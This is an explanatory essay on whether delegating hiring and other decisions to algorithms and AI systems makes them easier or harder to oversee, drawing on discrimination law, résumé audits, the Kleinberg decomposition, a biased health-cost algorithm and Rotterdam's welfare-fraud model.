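# Does delegating decisions to AI systems increase or decrease human oversight?

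## What overseeing a decision requires, and why human decisions resist it

Employers, lenders and landlords now hand many decisions about people to computer systems, which sort applications, score them and sometimes reject them before anyone has looked at them. Human oversight of these decisions means that applicants, regulators, judges or the organisation's own managers can find out how the decisions are made and correct them. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how delegation affects this oversight. Some argue that outsiders can store, re-run and test a coded rule, which they cannot do with a manager's reasoning. Others point to models whose workings nobody can understand and to records that nobody examines.

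Much of the evidence comes from hiring. The running example is an imaginary lawsuit from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). A real-estate company has hired fewer women than men. A woman it rejected has more years of schooling than the men it hired, and she sues. The company replies that it gives more weight to work experience, and the men have more of it. Her lawyers answer that this is a pretext the company came up with afterwards. The managers had looked at each applicant as a whole and formed a sense of who would be the best worker, without using a formula.

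Oversight capacity is what people can in practice do about a decision process like this one. It consists of five abilities:

1. Learn the criterion: find out what the company counts in an applicant's favour, and how heavily.
2. Test it on altered cases: submit the same application under a man's name and see whether the answer changes.
3. Compare outcomes across groups: count the women and men who applied, and how many of each the company hired.
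4. Get a true reason for one decision: learn what in fact led the company to reject this woman.
5. Correct or stop the process: reverse her rejection, change how the company chooses, or halt hiring until someone has fixed the fault.

An overseer can have one of these without the others. A court can order the company to reconsider her even if nobody knows why it rejected her, and a researcher can show that a name affects the answer without learning what else affects it.

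Whether delegation increases oversight depends on what it is compared with, and the fair comparison is with human decision-makers as they are. A model may be easier to oversee than a manager even if nobody can fully explain either one. Oversight also depends on whether anyone looks for errors, not only on whether errors can be found. A company could keep every score its software produced without ever comparing the scores of men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues expect algorithms to make discrimination easier to prove, but they warn that without rules on storing data and models, detection could become harder than it is today.

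### Two legal meanings of discrimination

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. A manager who marks an applicant down for being a woman commits it, whether the motive is dislike of women or a belief that they sell fewer houses.

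The second meaning, disparate impact, covers a practice that looks neutral but burdens one protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. Congress wrote a version of the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The rejected woman must first show that a "particular employment practice", such as the heavy weight on experience, causes the shortfall of women. The company must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it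 succeeds, she can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer women and that the company refuses to adopt.

A treatment claim therefore depends on why the company rejected her, while an impact claim starts from the counts and doesn't require proof of motive. That makes disparate impact the natural claim to bring when a decider's reasons are hidden, but also the more contested of the two. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the reading of Title VII long used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, is unconstitutional. It argued that liability for effects alone pushes employers to choose by race to avoid lawsuits. The office would presume that ordinary job requirements are job-related and limit liability to practices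 that point to likely intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The DOJ opinion does not bind Congress or private plaintiffs. It leaves Title VII unamended, and private and state-law claims can still proceed (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring, because it makes an employer show that a screening device measures what the job requires. Both sides must be able to measure a gap between groups and trace it to a practice, even those who treat the gap only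 as a clue to hidden intent.

### What outsiders can learn about a human decider

The woman's lawyers can put the hiring managers on the witness stand and ask what they were looking for. The managers may lie, or they may not know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), who found that people often cannot tell why they made a choice, even when they feel sure they can. People make many choices automatically and come up with the reasons afterwards. Cross-examination can expose a lie, but it is much less effective when a manager sincerely believes the decision was based on experience. This weakens both the first and fourth abilities, because the managers' testimony is the main evidence for the company's general criterion and for the reason behind a particular rejection.

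The criterion may also change from one decision to the next. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) of juvenile-court judges in Louisiana. In the week after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss, judges imposed sentences 7 percent longer on average, and the whole effect came from judges with undergraduate degrees from that university. A judge would be very unlikely to give the football result as a reason. Researchers found the effect by comparing many sentences, and questioning a judge about a single case would not have revealed it.

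### Résumé audits

Researchers can't show a manager the same applicant twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and expect two independent answers. Instead, they send invented applications to many employers and assign the names at random.

The best-known audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and within each pair they randomly assigned a distinctively white name to one and a distinctively Black name to the other. Of the 4,870 résumés they sent, those with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent. A white name increased callbacks by as much as eight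 additional years of experience did.

Those figures describe a labour market, and we can infer little from them about any one employer. In 83 percent of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. About 8.4 percent of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5 percent favoured the Black ones. A single employer who calls Emily and ignores Lakisha might have been reacting to some other difference between the two résumés, or to nothing in particular.

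In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters set out to identify individual companies that discriminate. They planned to send 1,000 applications to each of 108 very large firms, eight for each of 125 entry-level vacancies in different counties. They ended up sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names.

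A little arithmetic shows why the experiment had to be so large. If two groups of *n* applicants each have a contact rate near *p*, the standard error of the gap between them, roughly the amount by which chance alone moves it, is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.24 and 500 applicants in each group, the formula gives 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average racial gap. (The formula treats applications as independent; comparing applicants to the same job narrows the band somewhat.) A typical firm's bias would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance even after 1,000 applications. Detection was possible because firms differ a great deal. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could flag 23 firms as discriminating against them while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. Bias by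 sex was harder to detect. Some firms favored men and others favored women, with an average gap near zero, and at the same standard of proof the team could flag one firm as biased against men and none as biased against women.

The real-estate company would escape detection. Suppose it advertises ten jobs a year and researchers send eight applications to each. With 40 applications under women's names and 40 under men's, and the same overall contact rate, the gap between the two groups would have to reach about 19 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level.

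Audits have other limits as a means of oversight. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats them as tests of blindness, meaning whether a decider directly uses a trait such as race. They probably understate discrimination, because some employers may not notice the race a name signals, and because matched résumés leave out differences, such as neighbourhood, through which bias may also work. These audits also stop at the first contact, so they miss whatever happens in interviews. Kline and colleagues say that their experiment cannot identify the policies behind a firm's gap, and that it is unclear whether audit statistics alone would be enough to win a disparate-treatment case.

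### Comparing outcomes, and the problem of scattered discretion

A company can count its hires by sex more easily than it can send out fake résumés, but a rejected woman sees only her own result. Since 1966 the EEOC has required larger employers to report on their workforce each year using a form called EEO-1. According to Greene (2026), *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 report the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. The form covers only people who have jobs, so it cannot show whom an employer turned away. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). When the agency proposed the change in July, it argued that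 it did not need the data to enforce the law and that the burden outweighed the benefit.

A gap between the numbers of men and women hired may have a cause other than discrimination, such as fewer women applying or the men having more relevant experience. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination from the racial make-up of two parts of a workforce and required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice responsible. When people make the decisions, there may be no such practice to identify.

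The plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) faced this difficulty. They brought together some 1.5 million sex-discrimination claims against a retailer that left pay and promotion largely to local managers. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) recounts that the Court accepted that leaving discretion to managers can count as an employment practice, but held that the plaintiffs could not sue as one class because they had not shown a common way in which the managers used that discretion. The ruling did not clear any of the managers' decisions, but a plaintiff who can examine only one manager's handful of decisions has too few to show a pattern, as does the auditor of a small firm. The paper contrasts the case with *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in 2025 called an AI screening system a "unified policy" and let a nationwide collective action go forward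 on a preliminary basis.

### Correcting a human decider

People fare better on the fifth ability, at least for a single case. A senior manager can overrule the rejection the next morning, and the company can take a biased interviewer off hiring. Changing how the remaining managers judge is harder because, as Kim and Eisler observe, nobody can redesign the way a person thinks. Changing how a firm organises hiring may help. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at firms whose callbacks came from more centralised phone numbers, though this is a correlation and may have another cause.

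The law also limits correction, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters had outscored the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that measures a gap can therefore be sued for trying to correct it.

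### Four kinds of system

The real-estate company could replace its managers' judgment in several ways, and they differ greatly in what they leave for an overseer to examine.

The simplest is a scoring rule, a fixed formula that turns a few recorded facts into a score or a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the company gives two points for each year of schooling and three for each year of experience, and interviews anyone who scores at least 50. The woman, with 18 years of schooling and 4 of experience, scores 48, so the company rejects her. A man with 14 years of schooling and 8 of experience scores 52 and gets an interview.

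A learned model is a decision function fitted to data instead of written by hand. The company gives a computer the files of past employees and a result to predict, such as first-year sales. A fitting procedure, the trainer, searches for the function that best predicts that result. That function, the screener, then scores new applicants. It may combine hundreds of facts in ways its makers cannot put into words.

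The company could instead give each résumé to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with an instruction in ordinary English to rate the applicant for a sales job. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, using a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. The resulting model writes fluently but is not dependably helpful, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often on ratings of its answers. The weights then normally stay fixed, and the user steers the model through the prompt, the text it receives, which here would contain the company's instruction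 and the résumé. To produce a response, software repeatedly picks a next fragment and adds it to the text. It usually picks partly at random, so the same résumé can receive a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next. Users can also ask the model to write out reasoning before its answer, known as a chain of thought, and developers train many recent models to do this unasked. The model computes each new step from text that includes the earlier steps, which often improves its answers to hard questions.

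An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on outside systems. An agent told to fill the sales post might search a database of candidates, read their files, shortlist some, write to them and book interviews, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones. Software can store the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results as an action record. The agent may already have rejected the woman before a manager reads that record.

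## How a specified scoring rule lets outsiders trace a disparity

Suppose the real-estate company had used the simple scoring rule, which gives two points for each year of schooling and three for each year of experience. The rejected woman's lawyers could then work out by hand why she was turned down. She scored 48 points, two short of the 50 needed for an interview. One more year of schooling or experience would have got her an interview. Changing her sex would have made no difference, because the formula has no term for it. If the lawyers can show that the company already used the formula when she applied, they also know that it did not invent its preference for experience after she sued.

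A decision is traceable when an outsider can follow it back to the inputs, rule, data and steps that produced it. The formula makes this rejection partly traceable, but it doesn't show why a year of experience counts for more than a year of schooling. If men tend to have more experience, that choice may be what keeps women out. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that when a company fits the weights to data instead of picking them by hand, outsiders can use its records to answer this question too.

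### The trainer and the screener

In the working-paper version of their article, Kleinberg and colleagues concede that algorithms are opaque "not just cognitively but even mathematically", since nobody can tell in general what a program will do by reading its code without running it. They think this matters less than it seems to, because a discrimination case raises the narrower question of what produced the gap between the men and the women. An outsider can investigate that by examining the data that went into the program and by running it on chosen cases.

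The argument depends on distinguishing the trainer from the screener it produces. To set up the trainer, the company collects records of past employees, with one row per person. It picks the column it wants to predict and decides which other columns the trainer may use. The trainer searches those columns for the best prediction, and the company then checks the resulting screener on records it kept out of the search.

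The company's choices of outcome, inputs and training procedure determine the screener, which cannot add bias of its own, so any discrimination has to enter through one of those choices. Kleinberg and colleagues think people are wrong to worry most about the trainer's search, as they often do. If left-handed and right-handed police officers performed equally well in the past, a trainer will give handedness no weight, whatever the programmer believes about it.

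### Where discrimination can enter

A human manager can say she is looking for "good workers" without defining the term, but someone training a screening algorithm must choose a measurable outcome for it to predict. A police department that predicts arrests will hire different officers from one that predicts good relations with residents. A data-entry firm that measures output by hours at the desk may penalise women who spend less time there because of duties at home, even if they enter as much data as their colleagues. The worst choice may be to predict a human judgment. A company that trains its algorithm on managers' past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings builds their bias into it.

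Because a company must state its outcome, lawyers can also check that choice against its other conduct. Suppose a company chose on-time attendance because it knew this would exclude women, and now tells the court that it values attendance most. Years of its performance reviews and promotion decisions may contradict that claim.

The choice of inputs can harm a group even when every recorded fact is accurate. An employer might look up rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but make no similar effort for the two-year and for-profit colleges that Black students attend at higher rates. Or it might record which high school each applicant attended but not how they did there, so a strong student from a poor school looks the same as everyone else from that school.

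Leaving sex or race out of the inputs doesn't prevent the screener from relying on something correlated with the trait, such as a neighbourhood, and it can widen a gap. In one of the article's examples, managers rate men informatively but give all women the lowest rating. Without information about sex, the trainer has to interpret ratings the same way for everyone, so the screener underestimates women's future sales. With that information, the trainer can use the ratings for men and ignore them for women.

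Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect in survey records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. They simulated admissions using models with and without race, and held the academic standard constant by comparing classes in which 14 percent of those admitted would earn a grade average below 2.75. The class was 7 percent Black when the model left out race and 19 percent Black when the model included it, because test scores and other school records predicted college grades differently for the two groups. A court might well treat such a use of race as disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues think that judges' discomfort with it could hurt the people the law protects.

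Training gives a firm further ways to discriminate, especially through the choice of past cases. A firm could deliberately hire its weakest minority applicants for a while and then train on their poor results. More subtly, a manager who feels threatened by competent women might hire only women who interviewed badly. Because the interviews are not in the data, a model trained on the people he hired will underestimate other women with the same qualifications. This is an example of the selective labels problem, which arises because a company knows how people performed only if it hired them.

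Outsiders can catch some of these faults by running their own trainer on the company's data. If their predictions are much more accurate, the company's search was careless or rigged. They can also feed the company's trainer invented records in which women outsell men, and see whether the resulting screener still prefers men. Neither test would expose the manager who hired only women with bad interviews, since a second trainer would learn from the same distorted sample. The paper acknowledges that selective labels have received little systematic study and that a solution will probably need natural experiments, which social scientists use when they cannot randomise.

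### Splitting the gap into parts

An appendix to the article turns the three choices into an equation. Let *x* be a complete description of an applicant and *f*(*x*) the applicant's true productivity. A share *p*(*x*) of the men and a share *q*(*x*) of the women fit the description *x*. For any way of scoring people, *v*, the gap between the men's average score and the women's is

Δ(*v*) = Σₓ [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] *v*(*x*).

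The company knows neither *f* nor the whole of *x*. It replaces true productivity with an outcome it can measure, *g*, such as first-year sales. It replaces the complete description with a few recorded facts, *r*(*x*), such as schooling and experience. It would like a function *h* that turns those facts into a prediction of the outcome, but it has to estimate that function from past records and ends up with an approximation, *t*. An applicant's actual score is therefore *t*(*r*(*x*)), or *t*∘*r* for short, and the gap in average scores is

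Δ(*t*∘*r*) = Δ(*f*) + [Δ(*g*) − Δ(*f*)] + [Δ(*h*∘*r*) − Δ(*g*)] + [Δ(*t*∘*r*) − Δ(*h*∘*r*)].

Δ(*f*) is the real difference in average productivity between the groups, which the authors call structural disadvantage. The brackets give, in order, how much the company's choice of outcome, choice of inputs and training procedure added to the disparity. Everything on the right except Δ(*t*∘*r*) cancels, so the equation is true for any numbers.

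The parts always add up to the whole gap, but that doesn't establish that any of them is unlawful. A part can also be negative, so a bad choice of inputs can hide the effect of a bad choice of outcome. Nobody can calculate Δ(*f*) directly, because the company has no measure of true productivity. Outsiders can only swap one measurable outcome for another, or add a fact that someone recorded, and see how the gap changes.

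### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the real-estate company. Its screener, trained to predict first-year sales, picks the 200 applicants with the highest scores, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women. That is 13 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women, a gap of six percentage points.

The woman's expert first tests for disparate treatment by switching the sex on each file, and no score changes. She then retrains the model on the same records to predict sales over two years instead of one. The new top 200 contains 110 men and 90 women. Next she adds part-time experience, which the company had on file but left out, and gets 105 men and 95 women. Finally, she keeps part-time experience but returns to the company's original outcome, one-year sales. Suppose that gives 120 men and 80 women.

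| Outcome predicted | Part-time experience | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year sales | Left out | 13% | 7% | 6 |
| Two-year sales | Left out | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| Two-year sales | Included | 10.5% | 9.5% | 1 |
| First-year sales | Included | 12% | 8% | 4 |

If she changes the outcome first, that change removes four of the gap's six points, and adding the missing input, part-time experience, removes one. If she adds the input first, it removes two points and changing the outcome removes three. The total is five points in either order, but the shares differ because both changes correct part of the same underestimate of women, and the overlap is counted toward whichever change she makes first.

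Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 points to the outcome and 1.5 to the input, but this is only a convention for sharing credit. The appendix instead fixes an order. It measures the effect of the missing inputs with the company's own outcome still in place, and the effect of the outcome as though the inputs were complete. In the example, this means adding the input first, which makes the outcome's share three points. Lawyers defending the company's choice of first-year sales would prefer that figure to four, and nothing in the data would prove them wrong.

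The dispute over shares may not matter much in court. The choice of first-year sales accounts for at least half the gap in either order, so the woman can point to it as a practice that causes the shortfall. The retrained model also gives her the less exclusionary alternative she needs if the company shows a business necessity. In Kleinberg and colleagues' version of the lawsuit, the experts find that selecting on two-year sales has little net effect on the firm's total sales, so the company would struggle to defend its choice. If the alternative had reduced sales by a tenth, the model could have been used to estimate that loss, but the judge would have had to decide whether a fairer result was worth it.

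The remaining one-point gap may come from the training procedure, unrecorded facts, a fault still in the outcome, a real difference between these men and women, or chance. The screener gives the same file the same score each time, so a manager's mood adds no noise to the counts, but a different set of people might have applied. With 1,000 applicants in each group and about 10 percent selected, the formula used for the résumé audits gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the gap. A one-point gap could therefore easily result from who happened to apply, though the original six-point gap is far too large for that.

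### How health costs stood in for health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced a disparity of this kind in a commercial product (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). American health systems use the product to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools like it score roughly 200 million people a year. The product's makers had excluded race from the inputs.

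The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and records of the patients' health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

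The disparity arose because the developers had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles poor patients face in getting care even with insurance, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that accurately predicts spending will underestimate the needs of people on whom the health system spends less.

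To find out how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
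| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

In a separate simulation using the original scores, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase is an estimate of how far the scores departed from a ranking by illness, not a result achieved by a retrained model.

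After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's sample, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

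Human review at the hospital had achieved much less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. The researchers found that this difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

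This is strong evidence that outsiders can trace a disparity to one design choice and that changing the choice can remove most of it. The researchers had unusual access, though. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. Whether the scores were biased also depended on the outcome used to judge them. They were fair to both groups when measured against costs, the outcome the makers had chosen, so anyone who checked only that outcome would have approved them. To find the bias, someone had to decide that the programme was for the sickest patients and not the most expensive ones.

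Researchers can measure such a gap even when managers make the decisions without an algorithm. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to quantify "unjustified" disparities, in which a decider favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. The method disregards intent and applies to models too. Researchers can also retrain a model with one choice changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, to learn where the gap came from.

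### Three properties that suit disparate-impact law

Kim and Eisler argue more broadly that disparate-impact doctrine works better against algorithms than against the people it was designed to regulate, and they give three reasons.

Algorithms are consistent in the sense that they apply the same criteria with the same weights to every file. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the hour or on which one came first. An expert can run an algorithm on a population, separate the results by race and apply a standard significance test, knowing that a single practice produced all the results.

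An outsider can also reproduce the results of a specified scoring rule and run it again with altered inputs. This helps at every step of a discrimination claim. The plaintiff can name the algorithm as the "particular employment practice" that the law requires a plaintiff to identify. The company has to defend particular inputs and weights, whereas it could once appeal to a general impression of the applicant. The plaintiff can also test alternatives, for instance by dropping an input correlated with race or retraining on a more representative sample.

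On this last point, Kim and Eisler rely on work on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be about equally accurate at the same task. This is in tension with the idea that the screener follows mechanically from the company's choices. If several screeners would have predicted sales equally well, something other than accuracy determined which one the company used. In the equation above, the effect of that selection would fall under the training procedure, so that part can cover more than carelessness or bad samples.

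The third property is flatness. An algorithm has one set of inputs, one set of weights and one output. A manager's decision may combine stated criteria, mood, office culture and unconscious bias, any of which could exclude women independently of the others. To the objection that algorithms are black boxes, Kim and Eisler reply that human thought is one too, and that a disparate impact claim begins with results, which an expert can measure without knowing how the model reached them. They don't claim that anyone can understand a network with billions of weights, and they expect a company that cannot explain its own model to have trouble showing that the model is job-related. However, employers may persuade some courts with evidence of accuracy alone.

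Flatness describes the screener better than it describes the company. Kleinberg and colleagues call the people who build algorithms their "Achilles' heel", and an executive who chose first-year sales may have had motives as mixed as any interviewer's. Still, it is an improvement that the company makes this choice once for all applicants and that the choice can leave a record. The three properties help much more with comparing groups than with giving one rejected person a true reason. A scoring rule with two terms makes both possible, but with a complicated model, an expert can measure a disparity and still be unable to tell the woman why she was rejected.

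Few plaintiffs have won such cases, which Kim and Eisler blame mainly on a lack of information. They also warn that fixing a model may require a redesign that takes protected groups into account, and that the Supreme Court has grown more hostile to race-conscious decisions. Retraining on a different outcome, as in the hospital case, is easier to defend than adjusting scores by race, because the new model can still exclude race.

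### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

Managers might also use an algorithm to learn about their own biases. *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) describes nine experiments by Carey Morewedge of Boston University and two colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and a host's name that was distinctively African American or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias participants' ratings, showed them a set of ratings and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

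Some participants saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Others saw their own ratings labelled as coming from an algorithm or another person, and others saw the output of a real algorithm. People found more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were the same. The pattern held for age, gender and attractiveness. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They corrected those they believed came from an algorithm more readily than those they knew were their own, which reduced the actual bias in the ratings attributed to the algorithm.

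Morewedge argues that people judge themselves by what they remember thinking, which rarely includes race, but can judge others only by results. This explanation limits the effect to people judging their own decisions, and participants did see as much bias in ratings attributed to other people as in those attributed to algorithms. The effect therefore doesn't help an outside critic of the real-estate company. It might help the company's managers if they trained a model on their past hiring and looked at whom it preferred. But the experimenters told participants what kind of bias to look for, and a company may not tell its managers.

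In 2015, Amazon tested a program to screen job applicants and found that it marked down résumés from women. Morewedge attributes the result to bias in hiring by Amazon's managers. Amazon soon scrapped the program. Kleinberg and colleagues think a company in this position would do better to build a new model that predicts a more objective measure of performance, since the bias came from human judgment in the first place.

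### The conditions

Tracing a disparity this way depends on what the company keeps. Kleinberg and colleagues insist that every component, including the training data, "must be stored and made available for examination and experimentation". In the abstract of a later paper, listed under Sunstein (2020), the group concedes that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

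Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* explains what a regulator might require a company to keep on file: the outcome it chose, the inputs it considered and the sample it trained on. Kleinberg and colleagues expect companies to object that storage is expensive and that disclosure would give away trade secrets. On cost, they reply that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract. They answer the secrecy objection less fully. Public agencies often buy algorithms from private firms that refuse to disclose how the algorithms work. The agencies then often cannot afford updates, so a model may keep making predictions from data that no longer describe the people it scores.

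The argument also applies only to decisions that an organisation makes many times, so that there are enough past cases to learn from. The trainer, the screener and the data must stay fixed so that someone can inspect them later. Search engines and online advertising often don't meet this condition, because their trainers run constantly on new data and an earlier screener may no longer exist. A new law could require companies to store enough to reconstruct it, which the paper acknowledges could be expensive.

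Even among fixed systems, the paper covers only screening algorithms that a trainer has fitted to past data to predict a stated outcome. Other kinds, according to a footnote, "will require an independent analysis". The company's two-term formula falls partly outside this class if its managers agreed on the weights in a meeting. Outsiders can still use the formula to score any applicant, but they have no trainer to re-run and would have to ask the managers why experience earned three points. A company that gives résumés to a language model is further outside the class, since another firm chose the training data and nobody trained the model to predict sales.

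## What re-running a learned model shows and what it hides

The woman's lawyers could work out her score under the two-term formula by hand, which they couldn't have done with the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (Lighthouse Reports, 2023) describes how journalists obtained this model and re-ran it. The model took 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, and ran them through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, that ends in a number. Each tree had up to nine questions and corrected for the errors of the trees before it. The model then combined the 500 numbers into a risk score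 between 0 and 1.

Reading every question in the file would not show how much any one fact counts. A points table gives a fact the same value for everyone, but in Rotterdam's model a fact's effect can depend on other facts about the person. Lighthouse Reports found that being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 among people with children and by 0.022 among people without. The effect of any fact could shift in this way with hundreds of others, and nobody can keep track of that many combinations.

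### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: its owner may keep it secret, the people it affects may lack the training to read code, or it may be so complex that even an expert with the whole file cannot follow how it reaches a result. A judge can order a company to disclose its model, and lawyers can hire an expert to examine it, but neither step makes a model with 500 interacting decision trees comprehensible.

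Outsiders can easily mistake secrecy for complexity. American courts use a commercial tool, COMPAS, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and critics often call it a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from the tool's documentation that experts designed it by hand and that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

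Secrecy was also the first obstacle for journalists at Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom. They sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, but of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. After months of negotiation, the city also shared the model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts in a web file instead. The file's source code contained the actual records, without names, which the city later confirmed was a mistake. The process took nearly two years.

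### Re-scoring a whole population

Because the journalists had the model and the records, they could score the same people twice and change only their sex, which no résumé audit can do. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores came from sex alone. They also compared the men and women in the original data, who differed in other ways too. They made both kinds of comparison for each of the 315 facts, and counted anyone whose score was in the range of the top 10 percent as high risk.

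| Comparison | People as they are | Only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score nearly 0.02 higher |
| Parents | Over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

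Most of the gap for parents came from facts that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships. But the plain comparison understated how much being a woman raised the score, because other facts about the women lowered it. An overseer who ran only one of the two tests would have misjudged both effects.

### Stand-ins for race and sex

About 20 of the Rotterdam model's inputs concerned language. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor in the data, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. The city later agreed that language was an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

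A proxy is a fact that stands in for a protected trait. Proxies are harder to notice when a model combines several. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people with equal qualifications apply to the real-estate company. The company trained its screener on old ratings from managers who gave white applicants 60 points and equally qualified Black applicants 50. It left race out of the data but included postcode and high school. Four-fifths of Black applicants live in the south of the city and four-fifths went to East High, while the same shares of white applicants live in the north and went to West High. If past applicants followed the same pattern, the screener will score each combination of postcode and school at the average rating that past applicants with that combination received.

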